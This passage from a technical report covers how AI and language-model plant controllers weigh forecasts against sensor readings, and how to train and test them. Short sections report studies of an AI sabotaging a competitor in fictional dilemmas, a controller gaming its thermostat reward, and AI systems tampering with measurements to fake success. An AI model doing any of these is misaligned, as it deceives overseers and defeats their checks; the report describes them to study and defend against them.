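**Heaters.** A PID controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The agent proposed a power for each heater, and had to produce a new proposal if the first failed checks by other components. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5, which had the lowest error of the language models in simulation. The paper's abstract describes the agent's performance as similar to PID's, which is more accurate for the hardware result than for the simulated one.

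All the readings were correct, since the fan did cool the heater. The errors were in the models' forecasts. One model left out heat losses and predicted that the temperature would rise by 3.7 kelvin between seconds 3 and 30, while the physical equations gave a rise of 0.5 kelvin. A controller that relied on this forecast over its thermometer would turn the power down too soon.

**Fault recovery.** Here a monitoring program, which was not a language model, detected and identified the fault. One agent then planned a recovery and another chose the actions. A simulator tested the actions, and fixed rules accepted or rejected them. In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the agent used up its attempts and a fallback controller had to take over. The paper reports 60 runs per model for the mixing unit, but the five faults it lists had ten runs each, so the table uses 50.

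One of those faults was in a sensor. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in six. In its failed runs, GPT-4o-mini planned a route through bypass equipment although the normal route still worked. It recognized the sensor failure but responded as if the process had failed. With only ten runs, even the perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

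This test covered how to respond to a known sensor fault. In the tank, where the forecast is 5.0 metres and the reading is 9.2, the harder problem is finding out which is wrong. Vyas and colleagues left that diagnosis out because it requires a model to combine more kinds of evidence. They report that repeated attempts corrected occasional slips but not systematic mistakes. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and none of the runs that needed a second attempt succeeded.

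The simulator's output is also a forecast. The simulator can reject an action that would fail in the modelled plant, but it covers only faults that someone has already modelled. If a real valve leaks and the simulated one doesn't, the simulator may approve an action based on a predicted result that the next readings contradict.

**Grid diagnosis.** GridDebugAgent used GPT-4o to propose a change, such as a different generator setting. A solver then calculated the resulting voltages and flows from a model of the network, and the agent could try again. It repaired 8 of 13 scenarios on a network with 14 junctions, 6 of 13 with 30 junctions and 3 of 13 with 57. Across all 39 scenarios, it reduced the number of limit violations from 497 to 237. The baseline reduced them only to 475 but had a single attempt, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the solver from that of retrying.

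The results for GridDebugAgent include the number of tool calls but not the running time. A charging scheduler in the same paper took about 30 seconds to make three to five calls. At that pace, GridDebugAgent's 42.5 calls would take about four to seven minutes, which might suit a planning study but not a fast-moving emergency.

None of the scenarios could include a false reading, because every voltage and flow came from the solver. Rojas and colleagues propose that an agent report a number only if it came from a trusted tool and passed a check. They measure faithfulness as the share of reported numbers that match the tool's output, within a small tolerance. This measure catches invented numbers but not errors in the tool's own data. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, an agent that accurately copied flows calculated from MISO's outdated grid model would have misreported the state of the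 grid and still received a perfect faithfulness score.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done only in simulation. Its abstract describes validation on a lab-scale system for moving thin film between rollers, but the "real system" in the study is a second simulation with different parameters, and hardware tests are left to future work. A language model tuned a conventional controller until its tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a predictive controller. Some model parameters were off by up to 50%, so the result is useful evidence about coping with a wrong model. It doesn't show how the method handles false readings, because neither test scenario included a sensor fault.

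These control tests used language models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The newer models would probably have higher success rates, but the tests would still have the same gaps.

### Trained expectations and supplied evidence

A Kalman filter has an explicit gain that an engineer can read and change, but a language model has no equivalent. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the model's weights, which are fixed by training, and the text so far, which includes the readings. Expectations from training and evidence from sensors therefore combine in one calculation, and their relative influence can change with the wording, the order of the evidence or the subject. Rojas and colleagues point out that the model also has no built-in way to distinguish a number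 calculated by a solver from one the model generated.

Most direct experiments on this conflict use questions with known answers. Longpre and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and then asked models the question. The models often gave the answer they had memorised in training instead of the one in the passage, which corresponds to rejecting a sensor reading.

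In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the opposite error in later models. They gave six language models altered documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Even when a model's own answer was correct, it adopted the false one from the document more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the false value was further from the truth, and more often when the model had low confidence in its own answer.

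That pattern resembles an outlier gate. It makes sense for documents, where a very unusual dose is probably a misprint. In a plant, it could lead a model to accept readings from a sensor that has drifted by a few per cent and reject an accurate reading from a rare emergency. At Texas City, an accurate reading of 158 feet would have been far outside what the staff expected, and a model that predicted the levels they expected might have rejected it.

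Whether controllers behave this way is unknown, because the question-answering results only partly apply to them. A model can memorise an Olympic record but not the current level of a tank. Training can give it only general expectations about the tank, such as that levels fall during a startup or that sensors often stick. A controller may also have other instruments to compare, while a model in these experiments usually has only the altered text. Unlike a wrong answer to a question, a wrong control action changes the process and therefore the next readings. Those readings may expose the mistake, as when a level keeps rising after the model has declared the sensor faulty, or hide it, as when a controller drains a tank until a faulty sensor shows the expected value.

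The control studies contain a few examples of both tendencies. In the fault-recovery tests, GPT-4o-mini never left out a required action, but it added some that the supplied plant description did not permit. When a pump had degraded, 71 of the model's 184 activations were wrong because it also switched on the main pump. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the weaker model added "common-sense" reasoning that conflicted with the formal description. Vyas and Mercangöz saw something similar when they asked models to find a path through a diagram of plant states. After a failed attempt, they prompted the model to avoid the paths it had already tried, but most new attempts repeated one.

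When a tool supplied the number and nothing contradicted it, models followed the tool closely. Rojas and colleagues asked three models for the power flows on standard test networks, altering the loads because the original cases probably appear in the models' training data. On the largest network, with 118 junctions, the models' estimates without a solver were off by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line. With a solver, their errors were about 0.002 MW.

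Without the solver, the models' answers still looked plausible. On the largest network, their voltages differed from the solver's by an average of only about 0.8% of the nominal voltage. A model could come this close without calculating anything, because voltages in a healthy grid are usually near nominal. But the power entering and leaving each junction differed by an average of 61 to 95 MW, so a simple balance check would have rejected the answers. The test cannot separate the error due to memorised values from the error due to poor arithmetic.

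More evidence doesn't always improve an answer either. In another of these tests, language models predicted the output of wind turbines rated at about 1,500 kilowatts. Adding a weather forecast and some physical rules to the prompt cut one model's average error over 48 hours from about 1,070 kilowatts to 240, but raised its error over three hours from 147 kilowatts to 439. Recent readings are usually a good guide to the next three hours, and the longer prompt may have led the model to rely on them less. The readings in that prompt were also rounded into 16 levels, which could account for some of the added error.

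No experiment covered here tested a language-model controller under all three conditions at once: a forecast that disagrees with a reading, an unannounced fault in one of them, and a process that responds to the controller's decision. How often such a controller would ignore a true reading or follow a false one therefore remains unmeasured.

### Answers based on old readings

Even a correct answer can arrive too late if the readings change while the model is working it out. In the heater study, the simulation paused while the model worked, but the physical heaters stayed on. By the time the model reconsidered a rejected action, the temperatures had moved away from the values it expected. Vyas and Mercangöz give this mismatch as the main reason decisions took almost three times as long on hardware.

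The table shows how much this can matter for the narrow tank from the discussion of safety filters. The tank's pump can raise the level by 0.6 metres a minute, or one centimetre a second, and a reading of 9.2 metres leaves a margin of 0.5 metres after the filter allows for sensor error. The table uses the times from the heater study and Du and Chan's rule that the data in use can be as old as twice the time one answer takes.

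| Time to produce an answer | Oldest data in use | Possible rise in level |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 seconds (mean in simulation) | 25 seconds | 0.25 m |
| 34 seconds (mean on hardware) | 68 seconds | 0.68 m |
| 73 seconds (longest on hardware) | 145 seconds | 1.45 m |
| 93 seconds (longest in simulation) | 186 seconds | 1.86 m |

Only the first of these fits within the margin. An engineer who relied on the simulated mean would judge the agent fast enough, but the hardware mean is too slow, and a single long answer in either setting could overflow the tank. Du and Chan treat a failed call as a lost message, so the old settings stay in force for another round. If answers take 34 seconds, one failure raises the age of the data to 102 seconds, in which time the level could rise by about a metre.

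BCOOLER worked with older data than this. It had one minute to choose settings, then held them for the rest of a five-minute cycle. That was acceptable because the model had to predict only about 15 minutes ahead and fast conventional control loops kept the equipment at those settings. Slow decisions are a problem only when the process can reach its limits before the next decision.

Delay can also make a working sensor look faulty. Suppose an agent reads 7.0 metres in the narrow tank, thinks for 34 seconds while the pump runs at full speed, and then reads 7.34. If it still expects 7.0, the residual of 0.34 metres exceeds the 0.3 metres of error allowed for the sensor, and the agent might reject a correct reading. Adding the 0.34 metres that the pump supplied to the expected level removes the conflict, provided that each reading has a timestamp and the model has a record of the pump's activity.

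With this correction, the longer an agent takes to answer, the more it depends on its forecast of the present state, even if its instructions are to trust the sensor. If the outlet has jammed or the pump has stopped during those 34 seconds, the predicted change will be wrong.

Software can reduce the risk by taking a fresh reading just before it carries out the language model's answer, and discarding the answer if the process has changed more than expected. This has little downside in a slow process, but in a fast one the software may discard every answer, most likely during an emergency. A fast fallback controller therefore has to be able to act without the language model.

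## Training a controller to defer to the right signal

The weight a learned controller gives a reading depends largely on its training. Ordinary training prepares it poorly for conflicts between forecasts and sensor readings, because they are rare and plant records seldom show which signal was wrong.

### Why ordinary training falls short

Most forecasting models learn by minimising their average error, and rare events barely affect an average. A year has about 105,000 five-minute intervals. Suppose the tank's level departs from its usual pattern in ten of them, and a model that ignores the level sensor is wrong by 4.2 metres each time. Those failures add 0.04 centimetres to its average error. A model that gets all ten right but has 0.1 centimetres more error the rest of the time scores worse. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but if the usual error is 10 centimetres, reducing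 it to 9 still improves the score more than eliminating all ten failures would.

A simulator can produce as many emergencies as a designer wants, but it can also teach a controller to trust its sensors too much. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists perfect observability among the advantages of simulation. With a perfect sensor, the best gain is 1, so training under these conditions teaches a controller only to follow every reading.

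Plant records are a weak substitute for a simulator. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a building controller whose developers had no physics simulator and no permission to experiment on the building. They used the building's logs to build a substitute that predicted each step from the seven most similar past cases. Its predictions of an action's effects were fragile, and controllers trained in it from scratch moved into conditions that the logs didn't cover. Every fix that worked pulled the controller back towards the recorded data, which in most plants contain few cases of a forecast contradicting the sensors.

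Reinforcement learning can make a rare correct response rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a puzzle. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of facing a changed lock is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. On the last try, the hammer is the better choice if that probability is above 44%.

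The researchers trained small language models on millions of games by a player who switched tools with exactly these probabilities, then used reinforcement learning to reward success. This improved the models' choices: the chance of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But when the player in the original games switched after two failures in at most one in 232 decisions, the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs. The key still usually worked, so training kept rewarding its use and cut the already small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half.

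The training method makes a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. A group teaches the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups is

sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the chance that one attempt switches and wins, and N is the number of attempts in the group. Runs with an expected count of about 35 had even odds of learning the switch. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared once in 232 decisions.

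Suppose 1% of a tank controller's training problems contain a false reading, and the controller initially handles 2% of those correctly. If each group consists of 16 attempts at one problem, about 0.28% of groups contain a success on a false-reading problem, so it takes about 12,700 groups to get 35 successes. If half the problems contain a false reading, about 250 groups are enough. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and to models with at most 85 million parameters, but the calculation shows why designers should deliberately add problems with false readings.

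### Varying the simulated plant

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's physics between training episodes, so a controller cannot succeed by memorising one plant. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, used it for heating. At the start of each episode, their software draws 25 parameters that describe the building, its heat pump and its local controller. The learned controller doesn't receive these values and has to infer the building's behaviour from recent measurements. Between rounds of training, the software scores candidate buildings by

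controller's return − penalty for implausible physics + bonus for novelty

and makes high-scoring buildings more likely in the next round.

In simulation, this controller cost 8.7% more to run on the standard building than one trained only on that building. On a single sampled building with different dynamics, it cost 51.4% less than the other controller, but 46.6% more than a predictive controller that had the exact model.

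Training a controller under varied physics discourages it from relying on a fixed forecast, which helps when the forecast is wrong. It doesn't teach the controller to discount a sensor reading, because the varied parameters describe the building and its equipment, not thermometer faults.

### Injecting sensor faults

Designers can vary the sensors as well as the plant. The basic algorithm is:

1. Simulate the true state of the plant.
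2. In some episodes, choose a sensor and give it a fault, such as an offset, a drift, or a frozen or missing value.
3. Give the controller the altered readings.
4. Calculate the reward from the true state.

If the reward used the altered readings instead, the controller would learn to bring a false reading to the setpoint.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) tested sensors that failed by reporting zero, such as an empty queue of cars. Controllers trained without such failures became very unreliable when sensors failed. Training with failures slightly reduced average performance, but the controllers still did better than conventional ones that had correct data. A related method in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) removes a whole sensor's data at random, which encourages the controller to use the other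 sensors.

Training with sensor faults can also teach a controller to ignore a good sensor. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a controller for simulated walking robots trained with constant noise on one sensor and learned to ignore that sensor. This did no harm because the task didn't require it, but a refinery controller that learned to ignore a high-level sensor would be dangerous. The faults used in training therefore have to be intermittent, and the controller needs other evidence of when they are present.

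*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated vehicles to diagnose faults in their observations. A second network learned to choose the most disruptive errors within a fixed size limit. Each vehicle's controller kept a memory of recent observations, estimated whether the current ones were false and reconstructed the likely true values. The vehicles came close to fault-free safety and efficiency. The size limit excludes large errors on the assumption that they are easy to detect, but a slow drift can become large and still be hard to detect.

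Attackers can falsify a controller's inputs to do the most harm. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a grid controller on such inputs, and the controller kept voltages stable in simulated attacks.

Adding many faults to the training data also teaches the controller that faults are common. Suppose half of all training episodes have a faulty sensor, but only 1% of real readings are false. If the controller estimates an 80% chance of a fault, the odds are 4 to 1. Correcting for the real rate multiplies those odds by 1/99, which gives a probability of about 4%. Without this correction, the controller will reject many true alarms.

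Information about the true fault can also help in training, where a simulator can supply it, even though a real controller won't have it. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to score the controller's actions only during training. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) gives the fault information only to the critic while training a robot to reach a target with faulty thrusters and no sensor to detect the fault. Because the faults were in the thrusters, the method still needs to be tested with false sensor readings.

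### Learning only a correction

Engineers can also limit what a model is able to learn. They keep a physical model and train a network only on its errors:

forecast = physical model + learned correction, with the correction kept within ±c

Suppose the flow balance predicts a tank level of 5.0 metres and the network's correction is capped at c = 0.3 metres. The forecast then stays between 4.7 and 5.3 metres, so a reading of 9.2 leaves a residual of at least 3.9. Without the cap, a network trained on a drifting sensor's records might learn to predict 9.2, and the forecast would no longer conflict with the reading. But when the plant really changes, the capped correction may be too small to keep up.

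The same idea works for a controller's actions. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) adds a learned correction to a frozen controller for simulated robots, and the correction acts only after performance has been poor for a while. The method ranked first or second in every fault setting tested. The faults affected actuators, dynamics and surroundings, so the results don't cover false sensor readings.

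A fixed filter in front of the controller can sometimes replace retraining. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) uses such a filter in simulated fluid flow, giving the filter's own prediction a weight of 0.9 and the noisy reading 0.1. With the filter, the unchanged controller reached a cost of 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a controller trained by a standard method. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.1 to 7.1, within the 10% margin the researchers had set beforehand.

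An engineer can see and change this filter's gain. But with a gain of 0.1, the filter needs 22 readings after a change its model doesn't predict to close 90% of the gap between its estimate and the sensor reading. It is equally slow whether the sensor has failed or the emergency is real.

### Putting a limit in the training objective

A reward that combines energy savings and safety lets a large enough saving pay for a violation. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them:

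maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the controller's policy, or rule for choosing actions. J_r is its expected total reward, J_c is its expected total violation, and d is the violation allowed. Most methods turn this into one objective with a multiplier λ, which sets the price of a violation:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

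new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_c − d))

where η is the step size. If λ is 2, η is 0.5, the violation is 0.3 and the limit is 0.1, λ rises to 2.1. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit. A designer can use one limit for overflows and another for needless stops, each with its own multiplier, so that the controller cannot avoid one error simply by committing the other.

The limit d applies only to the average across episodes. If d is 0.01 metres per episode, a controller that exceeds the tank's limit by one metre in one episode out of 200 still passes, because its average is 0.005 metres.

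*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) set d to zero for a simulated heating system. Constrained controllers left less discomfort than controllers with a large fixed penalty for it, but used 7% to 33% more energy. They could not remove all discomfort because the building had no cooling and could start outside the comfort range.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a multiplier with a hard override, which replaces an action when a check predicts a violation. With the multiplier, the best models had violation rates of 7.95% on a simulated pendulum and 35.40% on a quadrotor, though almost none on a cart that balances a pole. The override had no violations in any case because its design rules them out. A hard limit therefore still needs separate enforcement, even when training uses a multiplier.

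### Calibrated uncertainty and handing over

A controller can hand over to a fallback when it is unsure, but training on outcomes can distort its measure of confidence. In the chest puzzle, there was a 57% probability that the lock had changed after two failures, yet the trained models chose the hammer 77% of the time. This helped them win, but that rate was no longer an estimate of the probability that the lock had changed.

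A separate diagnostic model can learn that probability if its score rewards accuracy. Suppose a sensor is faulty with probability p and the model reports q. With a squared-error score, its expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q, the controller's estimated probability of a fault, is 2(q − p), so the penalty is smallest when q equals the true probability p. Engineers can then correct q for the share of faults in the training data and compare it with a threshold based on how much harm each type of error would do. They can also check the forecast's stated uncertainty against its recent errors, as in conformal intervals.

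*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty for a local power grid. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the process itself, such as clouds passing over solar panels, and more data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. Several versions of the critic each predict a range of future costs for the proposed action. If they agree on a wide range, that indicates aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between their ranges indicate epistemic uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over.

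With this distinction, variable weather alone does not trigger a handover. However, a plausible false reading may look like ordinary data, so the critics may agree and the learned controller stays in charge. Even if a handover happens, the optimiser will act on the same false reading unless it has another source of evidence.

### Fine-tuning language models on conflicts

Telling a language model that evidence looks wrong may not stop it from accepting that evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested two small models on false medical evidence, with a separate detector's warnings in the prompt. The models' reasoning showed more awareness of the problem, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

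Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can make a model rely more on its memory or more on the text it is given. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), training on examples whose answers the model already knows increases its reliance on memory, while training on examples in which the text contradicts its memory and counts as correct increases its reliance on the text. A plant operator who used only the second kind would be training the model to accept any sensor reading.

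Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, trained the model Llama-3-8B on both kinds of conflict. For each question, the model wrote one line of reasoning that chose the correct source and one that chose the wrong source. Training then made the correct reasoning more likely. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy with a true document | Accuracy with a false document |
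|---|---|---|
| Answer from the document | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Prompt to compare the document with memory | 79.5% | 27.5% |
| Same comparison after training | 82.5% | 42.3% |

Training improved accuracy with both true and false documents compared with prompting alone. With false documents, accuracy came close to its ceiling of about 47%, the share of questions the model could answer without any document. But with true documents, the trained model was still less accurate than a model that simply used them. The trained model is more accurate overall only if more than about 22.5% of documents are false. If 1% were false, as in the earlier level-sensor example, the trained model would be right 82% of the time and the model that simply used the documents 91%. A test with equal numbers of true and false readings can therefore favour a model that would do worse in a plant where few readings are false.

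The training examples also need to pair each situation with both a true and a false reading, along with the evidence that distinguishes them. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that when examples with sufficient and insufficient evidence came from different datasets, models learned to recognise the dataset. Similarly, if every false reading in a plant's training set came from one tank, a model could learn to distrust all readings from that tank. Pairing removes this shortcut. The examples should also include conflicts between sensors, because examples of a sensor contradicting a forecast may not teach a model what to do when two sensors contradict each other. *ReCon* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text, separating conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memory from conflicts between two supplied texts.

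*DisentQA* (2022) trains a model to give one answer from memory and another from the supplied text. A controller trained this way would give its forecast and the sensor reading separately, so ordinary software could calculate the residual.

Fine-tuning has had weaker results when a model must override one belief and keep using others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the prompt added new information, but stayed near the 50% expected from guessing when the prompt contradicted its stored knowledge. Fine-tuning also often damaged the models' stored knowledge. A controller faces a similar task when it must account for a jammed outlet but still use the rest of its knowledge about the tank.

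The content of training examples may matter more than their resemblance to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional ethical dilemmas rather than industrial control, such as whether an AI would sabotage a competitor to reach its goal. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved behaviour on a broader assessment.

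By analogy, a training example for a plant controller could explain that a level reading is doubtful because it hasn't changed even though two pumps have run for twelve minutes. That reason applies to other tanks, unlike a bare instruction to ignore the sensor. These studies did not test whether explanations improve control in the same way.

### When the reward depends on a reading

All these methods become risky if the reward comes from a reading the controller can influence. A controller rewarded when a thermostat shows 20 degrees may learn to blow cold air at the thermostat and leave the room hot. Rewarding deference to the thermostat would make this worse.

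A poorly placed sensor can cause a mild version of this problem without any such strategy. In the home trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the learned controller used the temperature of the air returning from the house, but the thermostat used a local sensor. The thermostat often reached its target early and switched the system off, so the system used less energy than predicted and the controller learned from misleading data.

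*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) covers cases in which an AI system deliberately manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. The researchers built four datasets of text and code with examples of tampering, rather than training a system to tamper. In one dataset, a short program may remove a diamond from a vault and alter the three checks meant to detect the loss. A detector has to distinguish real successes from fake ones without labelled examples of successful tampering.

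One method looks for failed tampering. When two checks report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such cases from a language model's internal activity, then used it on cases where all three checks agreed. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. The failed-tampering method did best on a set of stories about AI systems with profit targets but was far from perfect, and no method did well on a set of faulty programs. The models were small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best detectors could work now.

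In a plant, a designer can make tampering harder before trying to detect it. During training in a simulator, calculating the reward from the true state removes the incentive to tamper, because cooling the simulated thermostat earns no reward if the room stays hot. A controller that keeps learning on real equipment needs rewards based on sensors it can affect only by changing the process itself, such as thermometers spread around the room.

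Engineers can also keep one sensor out of both the controller's inputs and its reward, and use it only for audits. If they start rewarding the controller based on that sensor's readings, the controller could learn to manipulate them, and the engineers will need a new independent check.

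## Testing and verifying deference

Appropriate deference means following a reading when it is sound and doubting it when independent evidence contradicts it. To test for this, engineers need cases in which they know the true value, and they need to count wrongly followed readings and wrongly doubted readings separately.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what matters:

- The false-override rate is the share of true readings that the controller acts against.
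- The false-following rate is the share of false readings that it acts on as if they were true.
- The recognition time runs from the start of a conflict until the controller flags it.
- The breach record covers how often, how far and for how long the true value is outside an engineering limit.

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious fault. If 1% of readings are false, a controller that follows every reading is right 99% of the time, even though it follows every false reading (a false-following rate of 100%).

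An average recognition time can mislead in the same way. The tank's controller may have three minutes to resolve a conflict. If it recognises nine conflicts in ten seconds each and a tenth in ten minutes, its average is 69 seconds, but the tank may overflow during the tenth. The share of conflicts that the controller recognises in time is a more useful measure.

### A test table for the tank

Suppose the pump must stop if the true level is 9.0 metres or higher, and must otherwise keep running. Each row of this table contains two tests, one where the forecast is right and one where it is wrong. An accurate pressure gauge further down the line is available in all eight tests.

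| Sensor | True level (m) | Reading (m) | Right forecast (m) | Wrong forecast (m) | Correct action | Controller that always follows the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 5.0 | Stop | Stops, passes both |
| Drifting for an hour | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 | Run | Runs, passes both |
| Frozen | 9.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 5.0 | Stop | Runs, fails both |
| Falsified | 5.0 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 | Run | Stops, fails both |

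The controller that always follows the sensor passes four of the eight tests. It passes the drift tests only because a 20-centimetre error is too small to change the decision. If the drift continued at the same rate for 21 hours, the sensor would read 9.2 metres and the controller would fail those tests too.

A controller that always follows the forecast also passes four of the eight tests, as does any fixed rule that considers only whether each number is above or below 9.0. For example, when both numbers are above 9.0, the pump should stop if the sensor is sound but run if someone has falsified the reading. Each of the other three combinations also appears twice, with opposite correct actions. A controller can do better only by using other evidence, such as the pressure gauge or the reading's recent history.

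The failures also have different consequences, since a frozen sensor leads to an overflow here and a falsified one leads to a needless stop. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows the more dangerous failure in a simulated water tank. When the level sensor's reading dropped to zero, the controller let the water rise past the upper setpoint until the tank overflowed. Test results should therefore give the failure rate for each cell of the table as well as the overall rate.

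### Replay and simulated faults

Replay means giving a controller the recorded data from a past event. The data contain real faults, including ones that no designer would have thought to simulate. Replay suits load forecasts because the load hardly depends on the forecast, but the results can depend on which events engineers choose. A simple bias correction would have removed nearly all of PJM's forecast error on the evening of 23 December 2022, but only about a third of the error in January 2026. An engineer who replayed only the 2022 storm would have overestimated how well the correction works.

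Replay is less suited to testing control, because recorded data don't respond to the controller's actions. With the data from Texas City, engineers could check whether a controller would have stopped the feed by 10:31 a.m., but the recording would still show the feed running afterwards. The accident report may also have been in a language model's training data, in which case the model may recognise the event instead of diagnosing it. If every replayed event is a disaster, a controller that always raises an alarm will pass, so the test set needs plenty of ordinary days.

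A simulator can respond to the controller, and it supplies the true value at every step. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated four buildings with five zones each for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, each controller had to decide whether carbon dioxide had reached 1,000 parts per million and, if so, boost ventilation. An "oracle" controller used the true concentration, while the others used readings with noise, drift and gaps. In each run, all the controllers faced the same occupancy, weather and sensor errors, so any difference in results came from their decisions.

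| Controller and conditions | Decisions that differed from the oracle's | Needless boosts | Missed boosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading, normal drift | 2.59% | 1.31% | 1.29% |
| Latest reading, eight times normal drift | 7.00% | 4.07% | 2.94% |
| Median of last three readings, normal drift | 6.31% | 3.09% | 3.22% |

These are percentages of all decisions, and the oracle boosted ventilation in about 41% of them. Under normal drift, the controller that used the latest reading therefore missed about 3% of the boosts it should have made. Taking the median of three readings more than doubled the disagreements, because the median lags behind real changes near the threshold.

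The effect on the buildings was small. Even at eight times the normal drift, the share of time carbon dioxide was above 1,000 parts per million differed from the oracle's by only 0.2 percentage points. Needless and missed boosts partly cancelled out, and carbon dioxide builds up slowly enough that brief mistakes have little effect. Saad Saoud warns that a constant bias could do more harm than this random drift, because it would push decisions in one direction. Brief mistakes also matter more when a tank is nearly full, since one missed stop can make it overflow. The study tested no learned controllers, but the same comparison would work for an AI operator because it requires only a record of the actions.

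If a test uses the same faults as the training, a controller can pass by recognising their pattern. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which covers four datasets, uses separate faults for training and testing. It also reports errors with working sensors alongside errors during faults, so that a good result during faults doesn't obscure poor performance in normal operation.

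Tests also need simple controllers for comparison. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulates a cart that balances a pole using three sensors. One comparison controller ignores every sensor once it detects an attack and relies on prediction alone. If a more elaborate method can't outperform that controller, its way of choosing between sensors has no benefit.

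### Real hardware and shadow mode

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer and its network to a simulated plant that runs in real time. This can reveal late messages, missing timestamps and mismatched units, which a pure simulation often leaves out. But the method is slow, since running 3,000 ten-minute tests one after another takes about three weeks, while Saad Saoud's whole set of experiments took 168 seconds. A test on a real process can reveal more, such as the longer decision times that Vyas and Mercangöz found with physical heaters.

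In shadow mode, an AI operator receives live data from a working plant and recommends actions, but people or a conventional controller make the decisions. The AI operator can therefore encounter real sensor faults without putting the plant at risk, but such faults are rare. If one plant has ten serious conflicts a year between forecast and reading, collecting 3,000 would take 300 years, or three years at 100 similar plants. Engineers can get results sooner by running a second copy of the AI operator and adding false readings to its data, which is safe because neither copy controls anything.

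An AI operator that disagrees with the staff may still be right, so someone has to establish the true value later, perhaps from a dipstick reading or a calibration record. Agreement needs checking too. At Texas City, an AI operator that agreed with the person at the control board would have been just as wrong. Reviewing a random sample of agreements would catch some of these shared errors.

Shadow mode also can't show how the plant would respond to the AI operator's own actions. Engineers can only learn this by giving it control for limited periods, as in the BCOOLER trials. BCOOLER ran on alternate days for three months and made a decision every five minutes, or roughly 13,000 at each plant, but it probably encountered only a few independent sensor faults.

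### Searching for the worst case

Random tests can miss a rare but disastrous combination of faults. Falsification uses an optimiser to search for one. The optimiser simulates a fault, calculates the smallest margin between the true level and the limit, then changes the fault to make the margin smaller. Suppose a drift that starts at noon leaves a margin of 40 centimetres and one that starts at 11 a.m. leaves 15. The optimiser would try 10 a.m. next, and continue until the margin became negative or time ran out.

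*RampoNN* (2025) uses reachability analysis, a way of calculating every state a system could reach, to guide this kind of search. Any breach the search finds is a real failure of the controller, at least in the simulated plant. Finding no breaches is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist. The share of tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in service, because the optimiser deliberately looks for bad cases.

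### Reachability proofs for neural controllers

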